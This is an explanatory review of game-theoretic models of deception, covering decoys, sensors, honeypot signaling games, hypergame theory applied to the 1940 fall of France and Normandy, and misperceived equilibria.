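An attacker can learn from defences even if the deceiver is not trying to signal anything, since a heavily defended target may be a vulnerable one. Zhang and colleagues describe a signaling game by Powell in which the deceiver allocates its resources the same way whether or not its targets are vulnerable, so the attacker learns nothing from the allocation.

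### A sensor that the deceiver only partly controls

Deception is worth more when the attacker has some information that the deceiver didn't choose. In the last version of the game by Hespanha and colleagues, showing a unit means leaving it without camouflage. The attacker's sensor may miss a unit that the deceiver shows, and may find one that the deceiver hides. For each target, it reports only whether it found anything there. If a target has $n$ units and the deceiver shows $s$ of them, the chance of a report is

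$$\chi(n,s) = 1-(1-p)^s(1-q)^{n-s},$$

where $p$ is the chance of detecting a unit in the open and $q$ is the chance of detecting a camouflaged one.

The deceiver's best trick is to hide two units at the stronger target and show the single unit at the weaker one. The attacker can trust its sensor if the two hidden units are at least as likely to produce a report as the one in the open, which means $\chi(2,0) \ge \chi(1,1)$, or

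$$2q - q^2 \ge p.$$

If $p$ is 0.9, $q$ has to be at least about 0.68, so the sensor has to find about two-thirds of the camouflaged units before the attacker can simply act on its reports. If $p$ is only 0.5, a $q$ of 0.29 is enough. A sensor that is bad at finding units in the open is harder to fool, since the deceiver gains less from showing one.

When the sensor passes this test, the attacker should be naive and strike the target without a report, choosing at random if there are reports from both or neither. The value falls to

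$$\tfrac{1}{2}\max\{\,1-\chi(3,0),\ c_1+c_2-e_1\},\qquad e_1=(c_2-c_1)\big(\chi(2,0)-\chi(1,1)\big).$$

The sensor can reduce the attacker's cost very little. With $c_1 = 0.4$, $c_2 = 0.8$, $p = 0.9$ and $q = 0.8$, the cost falls from 0.6 to 0.588. If camouflage makes no difference, so that $q$ is also 0.9, the cost is still 0.582. In that case the sensor finds something at both targets 89 percent of the time, and the attacker then learns nothing about which is weaker. A sensor that could count the units would let the attacker strike the weaker target every time, at a cost of 0.4.

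The deceiver keeps showing its weaker unit even though the attacker can trust the sensor. With $q$ at 0.8, hiding all three units would lower the attacker's cost from 0.588 to 0.568, which is worse for the deceiver.

When the sensor fails the test and $c_1+c_2$ is at least 1, the attacker does best to ignore it, and the value returns to $(c_1+c_2)/2$. Suppose $p = 0.9$ and $q = 0.5$. The two hidden units at the stronger target produce a report 75 percent of the time. If the deceiver always showed its unit at the weaker target, reports would come from there 90 percent of the time, and the attacker would gain by striking where the reports came from. So the deceiver shows the unit 62.5 percent of the time and hides it the rest. The weaker target then produces a report $0.625 \times 0.9 + 0.375 \times 0.5 = 0.75$ of the time, the same as the stronger one, so the reports don't help the attacker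 choose between them.

Deception works less well when two units are a poor defence. Suppose $c_1$ is 0.2 and $c_2$ is 0.6. Against an attacker without a sensor, the deceiver would put all three units at one target and get 0.5. But when $q$ is 0.5, three camouflaged units at one target produce a report 87.5 percent of the time, and the attacker can then strike the other target, which is empty. To deceive the attacker, the deceiver has to split its units, which protects the targets less. The attacker mixes blind and naive play, and the value is 0.41 instead of 0.5, so even a sensor that fails the test helps the attacker here.

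Hespanha's later chapter on the same game, *Application and Value of Deception*, explains this as the cost of deception, which leads the deceiver to use it less. With these numbers the reduction is slight, since the deceiver still splits its units and shows the weaker group 94 percent of the time. The deceiver's payoff falls mainly because the sensor usually reveals three units at one target, which lowers the value of grouping them there from 0.5 to 0.41. Splitting the units is worth about the same as it would be against an attacker without a sensor.

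Hespanha and colleagues consider unreliable sensors likely in practice because a large region of possible values of $p$ and $q$ fails the test. The region covers two-thirds of the pairs in which a unit in the open is at least as easy to find as a hidden one. But real sensors are not spread evenly over these pairs, so this fraction doesn't show how common unreliable sensors are. The attacker also needs good estimates of $p$ and $q$ to know which case it is in, and the deceiver has a strong reason to keep the quality of its camouflage secret.

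The chapter concludes more broadly that deception does not depend on human weakness. Misleading a strictly rational attacker is part of the deceiver's best strategy, although the attacker loses no more than it would without a sensor. The chapter also describes deception in games where both sides see everything but one cannot calculate as far ahead. People exploited this limit in early chess computers by making moves that looked good for the computer within the few steps it could examine but were bad for it further on. In war, a diversion can similarly use up a general staff's limited attention.

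### How often should a decoy tell the truth?

In Hespanha's game, the deceiver fools the sensor by changing what there is to see. In *Games with Planned Actions and Scouting* (Kuhle, 2024), the deceiver instead tries to replace the real evidence with a decoy signal. The deceiver prepares one of two actions, and the opposing side wins if it matches the plan, so it sends a scout to find out which action is planned. Without decoys, the scout reads the plan correctly with probability $a > 1/2$. The decoy signal gets through with probability $\delta$, and the scout cannot tell whether it has received the decoy or the real evidence.

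If a share $\xi$ of the decoy signals are false, the scout's chance of reading the plan correctly becomes

$$\delta(1-\xi) + (1-\delta)\,a.$$

If $a = 0.75$ and the deceiver always sends a false signal ($\xi = 1$), the scout is right only when the decoy fails and the real evidence is accurate, which happens with probability $0.75(1-\delta)$. If a third of the decoy signals get through, the scout is right half the time, which is no better than chance. A larger share must get through to reduce a more accurate scout to chance, up to one half for a perfect scout.

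A decoy that gets through more often creates a problem for the deceiver. If half of the signals get through and all of them are false, the scout is right only 37.5 percent of the time. A scout who knows this does the opposite of what the evidence suggests and wins 62.5 percent of the time. To prevent this, the deceiver has to send true signals some of the time. Kuhle's formula for the best share of false ones is

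$$\xi = \frac{a - 1/2}{\delta} + 1 - a,$$

or 1 when the formula gives more than 1. With $a = 0.75$ and $\delta = 0.5$, three-quarters of the signals should be false and one quarter true, which brings the scout back to exactly one half. If every signal gets through, half of them should be true, as with the defence units that the deceiver reveals.

A military planner might send a true signal by sometimes putting the dummy tanks where the real ones are, which makes the enemy doubt all the other signals. An officer who has to justify each use of decoys separately would probably never do this, because it looks wasteful on its own.

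The deceiver needs to tell the truth only because the scout might catch on. Against an unsuspecting scout, it should always lie, which holds the scout to 37.5 percent in the example. Kuhle concludes that unsuspecting players are the most vulnerable to decoys, although the difference appears only when signals get through more than one third of the time. At or below that rate, the deceiver always lies, and a suspicious scout does no better than an unsuspecting one.

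Kuhle also finds that decoys are most valuable against an opponent who has the initiative, meaning the power to force a battle whenever its scouts report a good moment. If those scouts are right 75 percent of the time, the opponent wins 75 percent of battles, and decoys can reduce that to 50. When either side can decline, a battle happens only if both sides' scouts report an advantage. If the deceiver's scouts are right two-thirds of the time, Kuhle's formulas give the same opponent a 60 percent chance of winning without decoys and 33 percent with them, a slightly larger drop than when it has the initiative. The finding holds up better if the deceiver's scouts are right 90 percent of the time, because decoys then lower the opponent's chance only from 25 to 10 percent.

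The two-sided version also shows why commanders may be too eager to fight. A commander whose scouts are right 75 percent of the time may expect to win 75 percent of battles, forgetting that the enemy accepts battle only when its own scouts report an advantage. If the enemy's scouts are right two-thirds of the time, the commander wins only 60 percent.

### Decoys that give themselves away

Kuhle's scout gets no hint that a signal is false. Real decoys often leak such hints. A plywood launcher, for instance, has no engine heat. *Modeling and Analysis of Leaky Deception using Signaling Games with Evidence* (Pawlick, Colbert and Zhu, 2018) adds a detector to the signaling game. The detector gives an alarm with probability $\beta$ when the deceiver is misrepresenting something and with probability $\alpha$ when it is not. If the two probabilities are equal, the alarm is uninformative and the model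 reduces to cheap talk. If the detector is perfect, the deceiver can't lie.

Their example again uses honeypots. Real computers normally look busy and honeypots normally look idle, but the deceiver can disguise either kind without penalty. The attacker wants to attack real computers and avoid honeypots. The detector catches 90 percent of disguises and gives a false alarm on 30 percent of undisguised machines. The best strategies depend on the share of honeypots, which both sides know.

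| Share of honeypots | What the deceiver does | What the attacker does |
|---|---|---|
| Below 9 percent | Makes all computers look busy, or all look idle | Attacks everything |
| 9 to 19 percent | Makes all look busy | Attacks everything |
| 19 to 67 percent | Sometimes disguises either kind | Uses both appearance and alarms |
| 67 to 83 percent | Makes all look idle | Attacks nothing |
| Above 83 percent | Makes all look busy, or all look idle | Attacks nothing |

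In the second row the attacker ignores a detector that catches 90 percent of fakes. Suppose 15 percent of the computers are honeypots. After an alarm, the chance that a computer is a honeypot is only $0.135/(0.135+0.255)$, or 35 percent, because real computers are more numerous and set off most of the alarms. A correct decision is worth 15 to the attacker if the computer is real and 22 if it is a honeypot. Attacking after an alarm is therefore worth $0.65 \times 15 = 9.8$ and holding back is worth $0.35 \times 22 = 7.6$. The attacker does better by ignoring the alarm, so the deceiver does not need better fakes in this range.

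The detector matters in the middle row, where 28 percent of the computers are honeypots. The deceiver makes 53 percent of the honeypots look busy and 9 percent of the real computers look idle. The attacker trusts a computer's appearance unless the detector raises an alarm, in which case it usually assumes the opposite. It therefore attacks 75 percent of the real computers and 25 percent of the honeypots whether or not they are disguised, so it doesn't need to predict how often the deceiver lies.

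The attacker's choice of detector also affects how honest the deceiver is. Pawlick and colleagues call a detector aggressive if the share of disguises it catches is larger than the share of honest computers it clears, and conservative if the reverse is true. The detector above is aggressive. In the middle range, if both kinds of mistake hurt the attacker equally, it leads the deceiver to present 75 percent of computers as they are. A conservative detector of the same quality, with 70 percent detection and 10 percent false alarms, lowers this to 25 percent. Most appearances are then false, though the attacker knows this and allows for it. Pawlick and colleagues suggest, from numerical experiments but not yet a proof, that the attacker does best with a detector between the two, whose false alarm rate equals its rate of missed disguises.

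Pawlick and colleagues find that giving the attacker a better detector sometimes helps the deceiver, just as better observation can make feints more effective. Suppose 10 percent of the computers are honeypots. The detector that flags 90 percent of honeypots and 30 percent of real computers is too poor for the attacker to use, so it attacks every computer. If the detector instead flags 95 percent of honeypots and 10 percent of real computers (invented figures, put into their formulas), the attacker starts to act on alarms. It then spares about 10 percent of the real computers and about 90 percent of the honeypots. The deceiver benefits overall if an attack on a real computer harms it slightly more than an attack on a honeypot helps it.

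Pawlick and colleagues conclude that deceivers should not always try to remove every trace of deception, since the traces can deter an attacker. The launcher and its nine decoys could deter an attacker without any such traces, because an attacker who knew the odds would not fire. If the enemy doesn't yet know that there are decoys, a few visible ones might help the deceiver, provided the enemy doesn't learn to pick out the rest.

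## How does hypergame theory describe a player who has the wrong game in mind?

In nearly all the decoy models above, the attacker knows that decoys exist and how common they are. A player in a hypergame may not know this. It chooses the best option in its perceived game, the game it believes it is playing, so it can run into an outcome it never considered even when both players reason well.

### Rational on both sides and still surprised

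Peter Bennett proposed hypergames in a 1977 article in the journal *Omega*. Ordinary game theory usually assumes that all the players know who is playing, what each can do and what each wants. Under that assumption, a commander who loses badly either had bad luck with a gamble or made a blunder, which leaves out the case of a competent staff that prepares a good plan for the wrong situation.

Kovach, Gibson and Lamont (2015) report in *Hypergame Theory* that analysts first applied the idea to past military conflicts, where misperception and missing information are common. By writing down the game each side perceived, the analysts could show that both sides had chosen rationally and explain the unexpected result. A player may even think its opponent is irrational when the opponent is choosing well in the game it perceives. The blog post *Hypergame Analysis, Part 1* (2010) adds that deception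 is easier to model directly when the players can see different games.

### What a hypergame consists of

Trencsenyi, Mensfelt and Stathis (2025), in *A Survey on Hypergame Theory*, define a hypergame as a set of players $N$ and one perceived game for each of them:

$$H = (N, \{G_i\}_{i \in N}), \qquad G_i = (N_i, A_i, R_i).$$

Here $N_i$ is the set of players that player $i$ believes are taking part, $A_i$ contains the options $i$ believes each of them has, and $R_i$ contains how $i$ believes each of them ranks the outcomes. The base game is the real game, with every player's true options and preferences.

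Hypergame analysts usually rank outcomes instead of giving them numerical payoffs, so they do not have to decide how much worse one defeat is than another. But rankings alone are not enough to work out how often a randomising player should choose each option. In the example with the launcher under a rock overhang, the two-to-one split came from the exact chance that a strike there would succeed.

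*Hypergames and Bayesian Games* (Sasaki and Kijima, 2012) defines player $i$ as wrong about player $j$ when the options or preferences that $i$ attributes to $j$ differ from those in $j$'s own perceived game. This definition treats every player as right about itself. Aljefri's *Incorporating Misperception into the Graph Model for Conflict Resolution* drops that restriction, so it could also cover a commander who overestimates what his own reserves can do.

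Trencsenyi and colleagues take three terms for such errors from a 1988 article by Wang, Hipel and Fraser. A player underperceives the game if it leaves out something real, like the attacker who has never considered a decoy. It overperceives the game if it includes something that does not exist, as the Germans did in 1944 when they counted General Patton's invented army group. Wang and colleagues call the remaining cases misperceptions. In these, the player has a distorted view of something real, like a defender who knows both possible landing places but is wrong about which one the enemy prefers.

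A strategic surprise is an outcome that is absent from a player's perceived game. A receiver in a signaling game who strikes the wrong site is disappointed but not strategically surprised, because the receiver always knew that the launcher might be at the other site. By this definition, the landing in Normandy was not a strategic surprise for the Germans, who had always regarded Normandy as a possible landing place.

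### Four levels of awareness

The level of a hypergame shows how aware the players are of each other's errors. In the earlier launcher example, there is a decoy at A whenever the launcher is at B, and the recogniser reports either of them at A 90 percent of the time.

- **Level 0.** Both players know about the decoy, and the launcher survives half the time.
- **Level 1.** The attacker has never considered a decoy, and the deceiver assumes that it has. The deceiver therefore still splits the launcher's time evenly between the sites, while the attacker trusts the recogniser and strikes A after a report and B after silence. The strike succeeds $0.5 \times 0.9 + 0.5 \times 0.1 = 0.5$ of the time, so the attacker's ignorance does not help a deceiver who is unaware of it.
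- **Level 2.** The deceiver realises that the attacker has no decoy in mind and always keeps the launcher at B, which raises its chance of survival to 90 percent.
- **Level 3.** The attacker has found out about the decoy, and knows that the deceiver still thinks it ignorant. It ignores the recogniser and always strikes B, where the launcher always is, and the launcher never survives.

Let $G_{DR}$ be the game that the deceiver $D$ believes the receiver $R$ is playing. At level 2, the decoy is in the deceiver's own game but not in $G_{DR}$, and the deceiver exploits that difference. At level 3, the receiver's own game also includes the decoy, but $G_{RDR}$, the game that the receiver believes the deceiver thinks the receiver is playing, does not.

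A deceiver at level 2 cannot easily tell whether it is really at level 3. It acts the same way in both cases, but its launcher has a 90 percent chance of surviving in one and no chance in the other.

A hypergame with $p$ players at level $n$ generally contains $p^n$ games, according to *HYPANT* (Brumley, 2003), a thesis on software for analysing hypergames. Two players therefore have two games at level 1, four at level 2 and eight at level 3. Analysts rarely go beyond level 3. Niall Fraser and Keith Hipel, who developed much of the method, thought it unnecessary, and Trencsenyi and colleagues cite evidence that people seldom reason more than three steps deep.

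It can be hard to tell which level applies to a real dispute, because the level depends on what each side knew about the other's errors. Aljefri, for instance, models the 1956 dispute over Egypt's nationalisation of the Suez Canal at level 1, where at least one government misread the situation and nobody was aware of the error.

### The fall of France

The classic hypergame analysis is by Bennett and Malcolm Dando, who in 1979 applied the theory to Germany's defeat of France in 1940. In Brumley's summary of their argument, the French believed that Germany could attack either through the Maginot Line, the chain of fortifications in the south, or through Belgium in the north, and they had a response to both. They considered an attack through the Ardennes, the wooded hills between the two, but dismissed it as infeasible.

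The table shows the game as France perceived it. The rankings come from Fraser and Hipel's 1984 version of the analysis, as Brumley reproduces it. France's ranking comes first in each cell, and 4 is the best outcome.

| | Germany attacks the Maginot Line | Germany attacks in the north |
|---|---|---|
| France defends the Maginot Line | 4, 1 | 1, 4 |
| France moves north | 2, 2 | 3, 3 |

Germany does better by attacking in the north whatever France does. France should therefore expect that attack and move north to meet it, which gives both sides their second-best outcome. Bennett and Dando found no fault with the French plan, given the options France thought Germany had.

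Germany perceived a larger game, with six outcomes. Here 6 is the best.

| | Germany attacks the Maginot Line | Germany attacks in the north | Germany attacks through the Ardennes |
|---|---|---|---|
| France defends the Maginot Line | 6, 1 | 1, 5 | 3, 4 |
| France moves north | 5, 2 | 4, 3 | 2, 6 |

(The two tables rank France's results from moving north in a different order, but this does not change either side's best responses.)

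The Germans knew that France was playing the smaller game, so this is a level 2 hypergame. They could work out that France would move north, which made an attack through the Ardennes their best option. France expected its second-best outcome and got its second-worst. The attack was a strategic surprise because the French table has no Ardennes column. The analysis does not depend on Germany having caused the French error.

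Seeing the whole game would have helped France less than one might expect, because no cell in the larger table is a Nash equilibrium. If France moves north, Germany goes through the Ardennes. France would then rather be at the Maginot Line, but if it is there, Germany attacks in the north, and France wants to move north again. France would have had to make its choice unpredictable to Germany, like the crew with one launcher and two sites.

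Fraser and Hipel use a looser test, in which a player gives up a gain if the other side could respond in a way that leaves that player worse off than before. This test gives two stable outcomes, and Germany attacks through the Ardennes in both. France moves north in one, as it did in 1940, and holds the Maginot Line in the other. The same two outcomes are stable whether or not France knows that Germany could attack through the Ardennes.

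In this model, the missing option explains why the French were surprised but much less of why they lost. This is because neither table lets France place strong forces behind the Ardennes, as a commander who took the threat seriously presumably would have. An analyst who added that option might find that France's ignorance did far more harm.

### Could a Bayesian game do the same work?

The main alternative to hypergame theory is the Bayesian game, which Harsanyi introduced in *Games with Incomplete Information Played by "Bayesian" Players, I-III* (1967). Each player has several possible "types", and a type consists of preferences and beliefs about the other players' types. A player knows its own type and assigns probabilities to everyone else's. The signaling games in earlier sections are Bayesian games. In the feint model, for example, the attacker is either a type that cares about A or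 a type that cares about B.

Suppose the attacker in the launcher example thinks there is a 20 percent chance that the deceiver is the type with a decoy. If the launcher is at B, the probability of a report from A is then $0.2 \times 0.9 + 0.8 \times 0.3 = 0.42$. If the launcher is equally likely to be at either site, an attacker who receives a report from A believes there is a 68 percent chance that the launcher is there, compared with 75 percent for an attacker who ignores decoys and 50 percent for one who is certain there is a decoy. A Bayesian game can therefore represent degrees of suspicion, while in the basic hypergame the attacker's perceived game either includes the decoy or doesn't.

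Sasaki and Kijima prove that any simple hypergame, which is one at level 1, can be turned into a Bayesian game. Their proof follows an argument of Harsanyi's:

1. If a player does not know that someone else is taking part, the analyst adds the missing player with a single option, "non-participation".
2. If a player does not know about an option, the analyst adds it with a payoff so low that nobody would ever choose it.
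3. The players now agree on who is playing and what the options are, and differ only about payoffs. The analyst treats each view of the payoffs as a type.

In the French table, the analyst would add a column for the Ardennes and give Germany a payoff of minus infinity there. The equilibrium does not change, because a Germany with those payoffs would never attack through the Ardennes. France becomes a type that is certain it faces this Germany, when it actually faces a German type that favors the Ardennes.

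Sasaki and Kijima show that, for two of the usual ways of solving a hypergame, translating it into a Bayesian game leads to essentially the same actions. But most Bayesian models assume that all the players start from the same probabilities and update them with their private information. Sasaki and Kijima point out that a translated hypergame cannot meet this condition, since each player gives zero probability to the situation it is really in.

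The Bayesian version also takes more work, because the analyst has to specify what every type would do, including types that exist only in another player's imagination. In one of Sasaki and Kijima's examples, two players have four options each, and the Bayesian game has 48 equilibria. These equilibria lead to only three different outcomes and otherwise differ only in what the imaginary types would do.

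According to Brumley, Bennett objected that models in which players reason with probabilities about their opponents' preferences describe real players poorly, because real players do not reason this way. Other critics add that the probabilities are subjective and that choosing them badly makes the model inaccurate. This criticism also applies to hypergames. An analyst who leaves the Ardennes out of France's game has also made a subjective judgement, in effect setting the probability to zero.

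Under Bayes' rule, a probability that starts at zero stays at zero whatever evidence arrives. Suppose a French planner gave the Ardennes attack a 1 percent chance, then received a report that was 50 times more likely if the attack was coming than if it was not. The planner should have raised the chance to about one-third. The same report would have left the estimate at zero for a planner who had ruled the attack out.

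### Options that a player has never thought of

A better argument for hypergames is that a player cannot give any probability, even zero, to an option it has never conceived of. Harsanyi's second step assumes that the player knows about the option and has dismissed it as a bad one. Sasaki and Kijima accept that this assumption is harmless for a single decision, because a player who has never imagined an option will act the same way as one who has dismissed it. But afterwards, the player who had never imagined the option learns that it exists and may now believe it is a good one for the enemy, whereas the translated game gives it the lowest possible payoff.

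Two attackers might both strike site A and find splinters of plywood. One knew about decoys but thought no crew would bother to build them, so he has only one estimate to correct. The other had never thought of decoys, so he has to build a new model of the game, and he cannot know what else is missing from it. He may start to doubt genuine targets as well.

The definition of a hypergame does not distinguish between these two attackers. Sasaki and Kijima note that when an option is missing from a player's perceived game, the model does not show whether the player excluded it or never thought of it. Economists and logicians have since developed "games with unawareness" for the second case. *Knowledge Transfer as a Rational Choice* uses such games because their players may be unable to conceive of relevant parts of the situation.

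The argument from unimagined options is sound, but the fall of France is a poor example of it. By Brumley's account, the French had considered an attack through the Ardennes and judged it infeasible. A planner could have given that attack a small probability, so a Bayesian game could have represented the mistake. A better example would be a decoy or weapon of a kind that the enemy has never met.

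### Does the theory explain too easily?

Trencsenyi and colleagues describe hypergame theory as originally a tool for analysing past conflicts. Kovach and colleagues see an advantage in this, since past conflicts are easier to understand when the outcome is known. But an analyst who knows the outcome can always find perceived games that lead to it, by giving each player a game in which the option it chose is best whatever the other side does. If Germany had attacked the Maginot Line in 1940 and failed, an analyst could have written a perceived game for Germany in which the French had left the line almost empty.

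Fraser and Hipel's level 3 model of the Normandy landings reproduces the outcome of 1944, in which the Allies landed in Normandy while the Germans defended Calais. Brumley lists the preferences in all eight of the model's games. In the Allies' own game, they prefer landing in Normandy to landing at Calais, even if Normandy is defended and Calais is not. In the German high command's own game, Germany prefers to defend Calais wherever the Allies land. But Crawford wanted to know why the Allies would choose the less valuable place, and Fraser and Hipel assume that the Allies preferred it. They also assume the German mistake about Allied preferences, which the deception was supposed to produce.

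The same behaviour can also fit several hypergames. *The arms race as a hypergame* (Bennett and Dando, 1982) offers several alternative models of the arms race, each based on different perceptions that might lie behind the two sides' behaviour. An analyst would need further evidence to tell which model is right.

That evidence has to come from sources other than the outcome, such as war plans and intelligence estimates written before the attack. Historical work on 1940 gives the hypergame account some support. Shuster (2023) argues, against explanations that focus on doctrine and tactics, that the critical Allied failure came before the German assault began. The historian Ernest May held that the Allies' major error was to misunderstand German intentions, according to *Ernest May, ‘Strange Victory’*, a University of Sydney review of his book.

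May's explanation differs slightly from Bennett and Dando's, though. Misunderstanding an enemy's intentions sounds more like a mistake about preferences, while Bennett and Dando leave an option out of the French game. Either mistake would send the French army north, so the outcome of the campaign doesn't show which one the French made. The difference would matter to a deceiver. If the French had German preferences wrong, Germany had to keep them believing that it wanted to go north. If they thought the Ardennes impassable, Germany mainly had to avoid showing them that tanks could get through.

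Bennett and another colleague, Chris Huxham, made a more modest case for simple models. As Brumley reports it, building one forces the analyst to decide which features of a conflict matter and how they fit together, which is useful even if the model predicts nothing. To test a prediction, the analyst would have to write down the game as the enemy perceived it before the battle, and then see whether the enemy acted on it.

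## What is a misperceived equilibrium, and how long can it last?

In a misperceived equilibrium, each player acts well in the game it perceives, but at least one would act differently if it saw the base game, the game as it really is. The equilibrium lasts until the misled player sees evidence that contradicts its view of the game. For an attacker who strikes decoys, that evidence is usually the wreckage, so how long the equilibrium lasts depends largely on whether anyone recognises what the strike hit.

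### Strike now or look closer?

Suppose a recogniser has labelled an object as a missile launcher. The attacker can strike it at once or send a second drone for a closer look. The deceiver has either left the real launcher in the open or hidden it and displayed a decoy. The table gives invented payoffs for the attacker, and the deceiver loses whatever the attacker gains.

| | Launcher in the open | Launcher hidden, decoy on show |
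|---|---|---|
| Strike at once | 5 | −1 |
| Look closer | 1 | 3 |

Striking a decoy wastes a munition, while taking a closer look saves the munition and may lead the drone to the launcher hidden nearby. Taking a closer look at a real launcher gives its crew time to drive away, so the payoff is only 1.

If both sides know all this, both have to randomise. Let $s$ be the probability that the attacker strikes at once and $d$ the probability that the deceiver uses the decoy. Striking gives the attacker $5-6d$ on average and looking closer gives $1+2d$, which are equal when $d = 1/2$. The deceiver loses $1+4s$ on average with the launcher in the open and $3-4s$ with the decoy, which are equal when $s = 1/4$. At this equilibrium, the attacker averages 2.

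Now suppose the attacker does not know that decoys exist. Its perceived game has only the left-hand column, where striking is worth 5 and looking closer is worth 1, so it always strikes. If the deceiver doesn't know this, it keeps using the decoy half the time, and the attacker averages $0.5 \times 5 + 0.5 \times (-1) = 2$. The attacker does as well as it would with full knowledge, because the deceiver's even split makes striking and looking closer worth the same.

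Once the deceiver notices the error, it uses the decoy every time, and the attacker's payoff falls by 3 to −1. As with the launcher and two sites, the attacker's ignorance did no harm until the other side found out about it. Murooka and Yamamoto (2023) reach a related result in *Higher-Order Misspecification and Equilibrium Stability* for two players whose production affects a shared environment. The equilibrium can change a great deal if one player is wrong about the other's error.

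Suppose the attacker makes the opposite mistake and thinks the deceiver has decoys when it has none. The attacker strikes only a quarter of the time and, since the launcher is always in the open, receives an average payoff of 2. Had it known the truth, it would always have struck and received 5. The mistake lowers the attacker's payoff by 3 whether or not the deceiver notices, because the deceiver has nothing to change.

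*Modeling Deception In Information Security As A Hypergame* (Gutierrez, Almeshekah and colleagues, 2016) describes a deliberate version. To stop an employee from stealing data, a company's security administrator plants false invoices for deception software that the company never bought. If the employee believes there is a trap, the administrator does not need a working one.

### Which outcomes count as an equilibrium?

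Hypergame theorists disagree about what an equilibrium is when the players see different games. One answer is the hyper Nash equilibrium. Sasaki and Kijima, in *Preservation of Misperceptions*, write it as

$$HN(H) = \prod_{i} N(G_i)_i,$$

where $N(G_i)_i$ contains the strategies that player $i$ uses in the Nash equilibria of its own perceived game. Each player works out an equilibrium of the game it sees and plays its own part in it. In the example, the attacker strikes, the deceiver uses the decoy half the time, and neither knows that the other is working from a different table.

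A stricter definition requires the same outcome to be a Nash equilibrium in every perceived game:

$$SHN(H) = \bigcap_{i} N(G_i).$$

Sasaki and Kijima call this a stable hyper Nash equilibrium. The example has none, because the only equilibrium in the attacker's perceived game is a strike on a launcher in the open, while in the deceiver's game both sides randomise.

The names vary between papers and can be misleading. Trencsenyi and colleagues use "hypergame Nash equilibrium" for the strict kind, although the term sounds like Sasaki and Kijima's looser one. Gutierrez and colleagues take their terms from Wang, Hipel and Fraser. They call an outcome "hypergame-preserving" if every player perceives it as a Nash equilibrium, and "hypergame-destroying" if some player would gain by changing its action after seeing what happened. They use "snap-shot" equilibrium when the conflict ends after one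 round, so no player can change its action.

Gharesifard and Cortés, in *Stealthy strategies for deception in hypergames with asymmetric information*, instead test outcomes one at a time, and count an outcome as an equilibrium if each player finds it stable in its own perceived game. They assume for simplicity that both players see the same outcomes. When a player can't see an outcome, one convention counts it as stable for that player, because it can't plan to leave a situation it doesn't know about.

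In the example, the attacker sees neither cell in the decoy column, so both count as stable for it. The deceiver would not leave the cell in which the attacker strikes a decoy, because it would lose 5 by bringing the launcher into the open. That cell is therefore an equilibrium, and the attacker gets −1 there. The table compares the definitions.

| | Deceiver has not noticed the error | Deceiver has noticed it |
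|---|---|---|
| Hyper Nash | Attacker strikes, decoy half the time: 2 | Attacker strikes, decoy every time: −1 |
| Stable hyper Nash | None | None |
| Unseen outcomes count as stable | Attacker strikes, decoy every time: −1 | Attacker strikes, decoy every time: −1 |

(For a deceiver that has noticed, the hyper Nash row lets it choose its best response to the strike it expects.)

Counting unseen outcomes as stable gives the wrong answer in the left-hand column, since a deceiver that doesn't know about the error has no reason to use the decoy every time. It can also let in outcomes that the players would never bring about. By the looser test that Fraser and Hipel applied to the fall of France, the cell in which the attacker looks closer at a decoy is also an equilibrium, because the deceiver would like to move the launcher back into the open but fears a strike, and the attacker cannot see the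 cell. But this attacker always strikes, so it would never look closer. The hyper Nash equilibrium predicts a single encounter better because it starts from what each player would choose.

### What the theorems guarantee

Sasaki, Kobayashi and Kijima prove in *Mixed Extension of Hypergames and Its Applications to Inspection Games* that every finite hypergame has at least one hyper Nash equilibrium if the players can randomise. Each player's perceived game is finite, so by Nash's theorem it has an equilibrium, and combining each player's strategy from their own game gives a hyper Nash equilibrium. The deceiver's game in the example has no equilibrium without randomising. The theorem doesn't guarantee that the players will act as their opponents expect. The attacker, for instance, expects a payoff of 5 from every strike but averages 2.

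A small misjudgement of the other side's payoffs shifts the equilibrium only slightly. If the attacker knows about decoys but overestimates the deceiver's cost per decoy by 1, it strikes three-eighths of the time instead of a quarter. Its average payoff stays at 2 until the deceiver notices and starts using the decoy every time, then falls to 1.5. An attacker that leaves decoys out of the game altogether loses six times as much.

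In their own example, a traveller may smuggle wine and customs officers may check him. He smuggles 53 percent of the time if he judges the officers' costs correctly, and 42 percent if he thinks a check costs them 2 less than it does. They suggest that customs could act strict to encourage that mistake.

The receiver can also mislead, by appearing more willing to check than it is. If the attacker in the strike-or-look game convinces the deceiver that a closer look reduces the attacker's payoff by 1 less than it really does, the deceiver will expect more closer looks and use the decoy only 37.5 percent of the time. The attacker can then strike every time and average 2.75.

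A stable hyper Nash equilibrium need not exist, but Sasaki and Kijima prove that when one does, it is also a Nash equilibrium of the base game. Each player is right about its own payoffs, so a player with no reason to change its action in its perceived game has none in the base game either. They prove this only for players who misjudge each other's payoffs, because the base game may be undefined if players are unaware of some options. For instance, an attacker who has never imagined a decoy has no payoff for striking one.

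In a zero-sum game, every Nash equilibrium gives the attacker the same average payoff. So if the attacker is wrong only about preferences and sees the results of its actions correctly, a stable hyper Nash equilibrium leaves it no worse off than full knowledge would. The deceiver therefore gains nothing from the attacker's error while the equilibrium is stable.

The limit doesn't apply when the two sides share some interests. In one of Sasaki and Kijima's examples, two players settle at an outcome that each ranks third out of four. Both would get their best outcome if they understood each other, but nothing surprises them, so they don't look for the mistake.

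### What repeated encounters teach

Sasaki and Kijima use the example of a couple to explain why some errors survive repetition. Each must choose between a boxing match and a concert without consulting the other, and both would rather go out together than alone. Suppose he thinks she has no interest in boxing, and she thinks he has no interest in music. He goes to the concert, she goes to the boxing match, and both find out that they were wrong. But if he thinks instead that she likes boxing as much as he does, both go to the boxing match, and each finds the other there as expected. He may never learn that she would have preferred the concert.

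The error can last indefinitely only if two further conditions hold. The players must receive no information they haven't looked for, and neither can be so unhappy with the result that they start asking questions. *Hypergames and Cyber-Physical Security for Control Systems* (2018) gives the same reason for stability, that players who do what the others expect have no motive to revise their perceptions. In war, the first condition seldom holds for long, because prisoners talk and allies share photographs.

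An attacker who has never heard of decoys learns about them when it finds plywood in the wreckage. If it assesses the damage accurately, the deceiver's extra 3 lasts for one encounter, after which both sides know about decoys and the average returns to 2. *Synthesis of Deceptive Strategies in Reachability Games with Action Misperception* (2021) represents this kind of change with an "inference graph", which tracks how the misled player's perceived game changes during play.

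The deceiver might then want to save the surprise for an encounter that matters more. Suppose $n$ ordinary encounters come first, followed by one with stakes $K$ times as high. If the deceiver uses the decoy at once, the attacker gets −1, then 2 in each of the other $n-1$ ordinary encounters, then $2K$. If the deceiver waits, it must leave the launcher in the open to keep the secret, so the attacker gets $5n$ and then $-K$. Waiting is better for the deceiver only if

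$$5n - K < 2n - 3 + 2K, \quad\text{that is,}\quad K > n+1.$$

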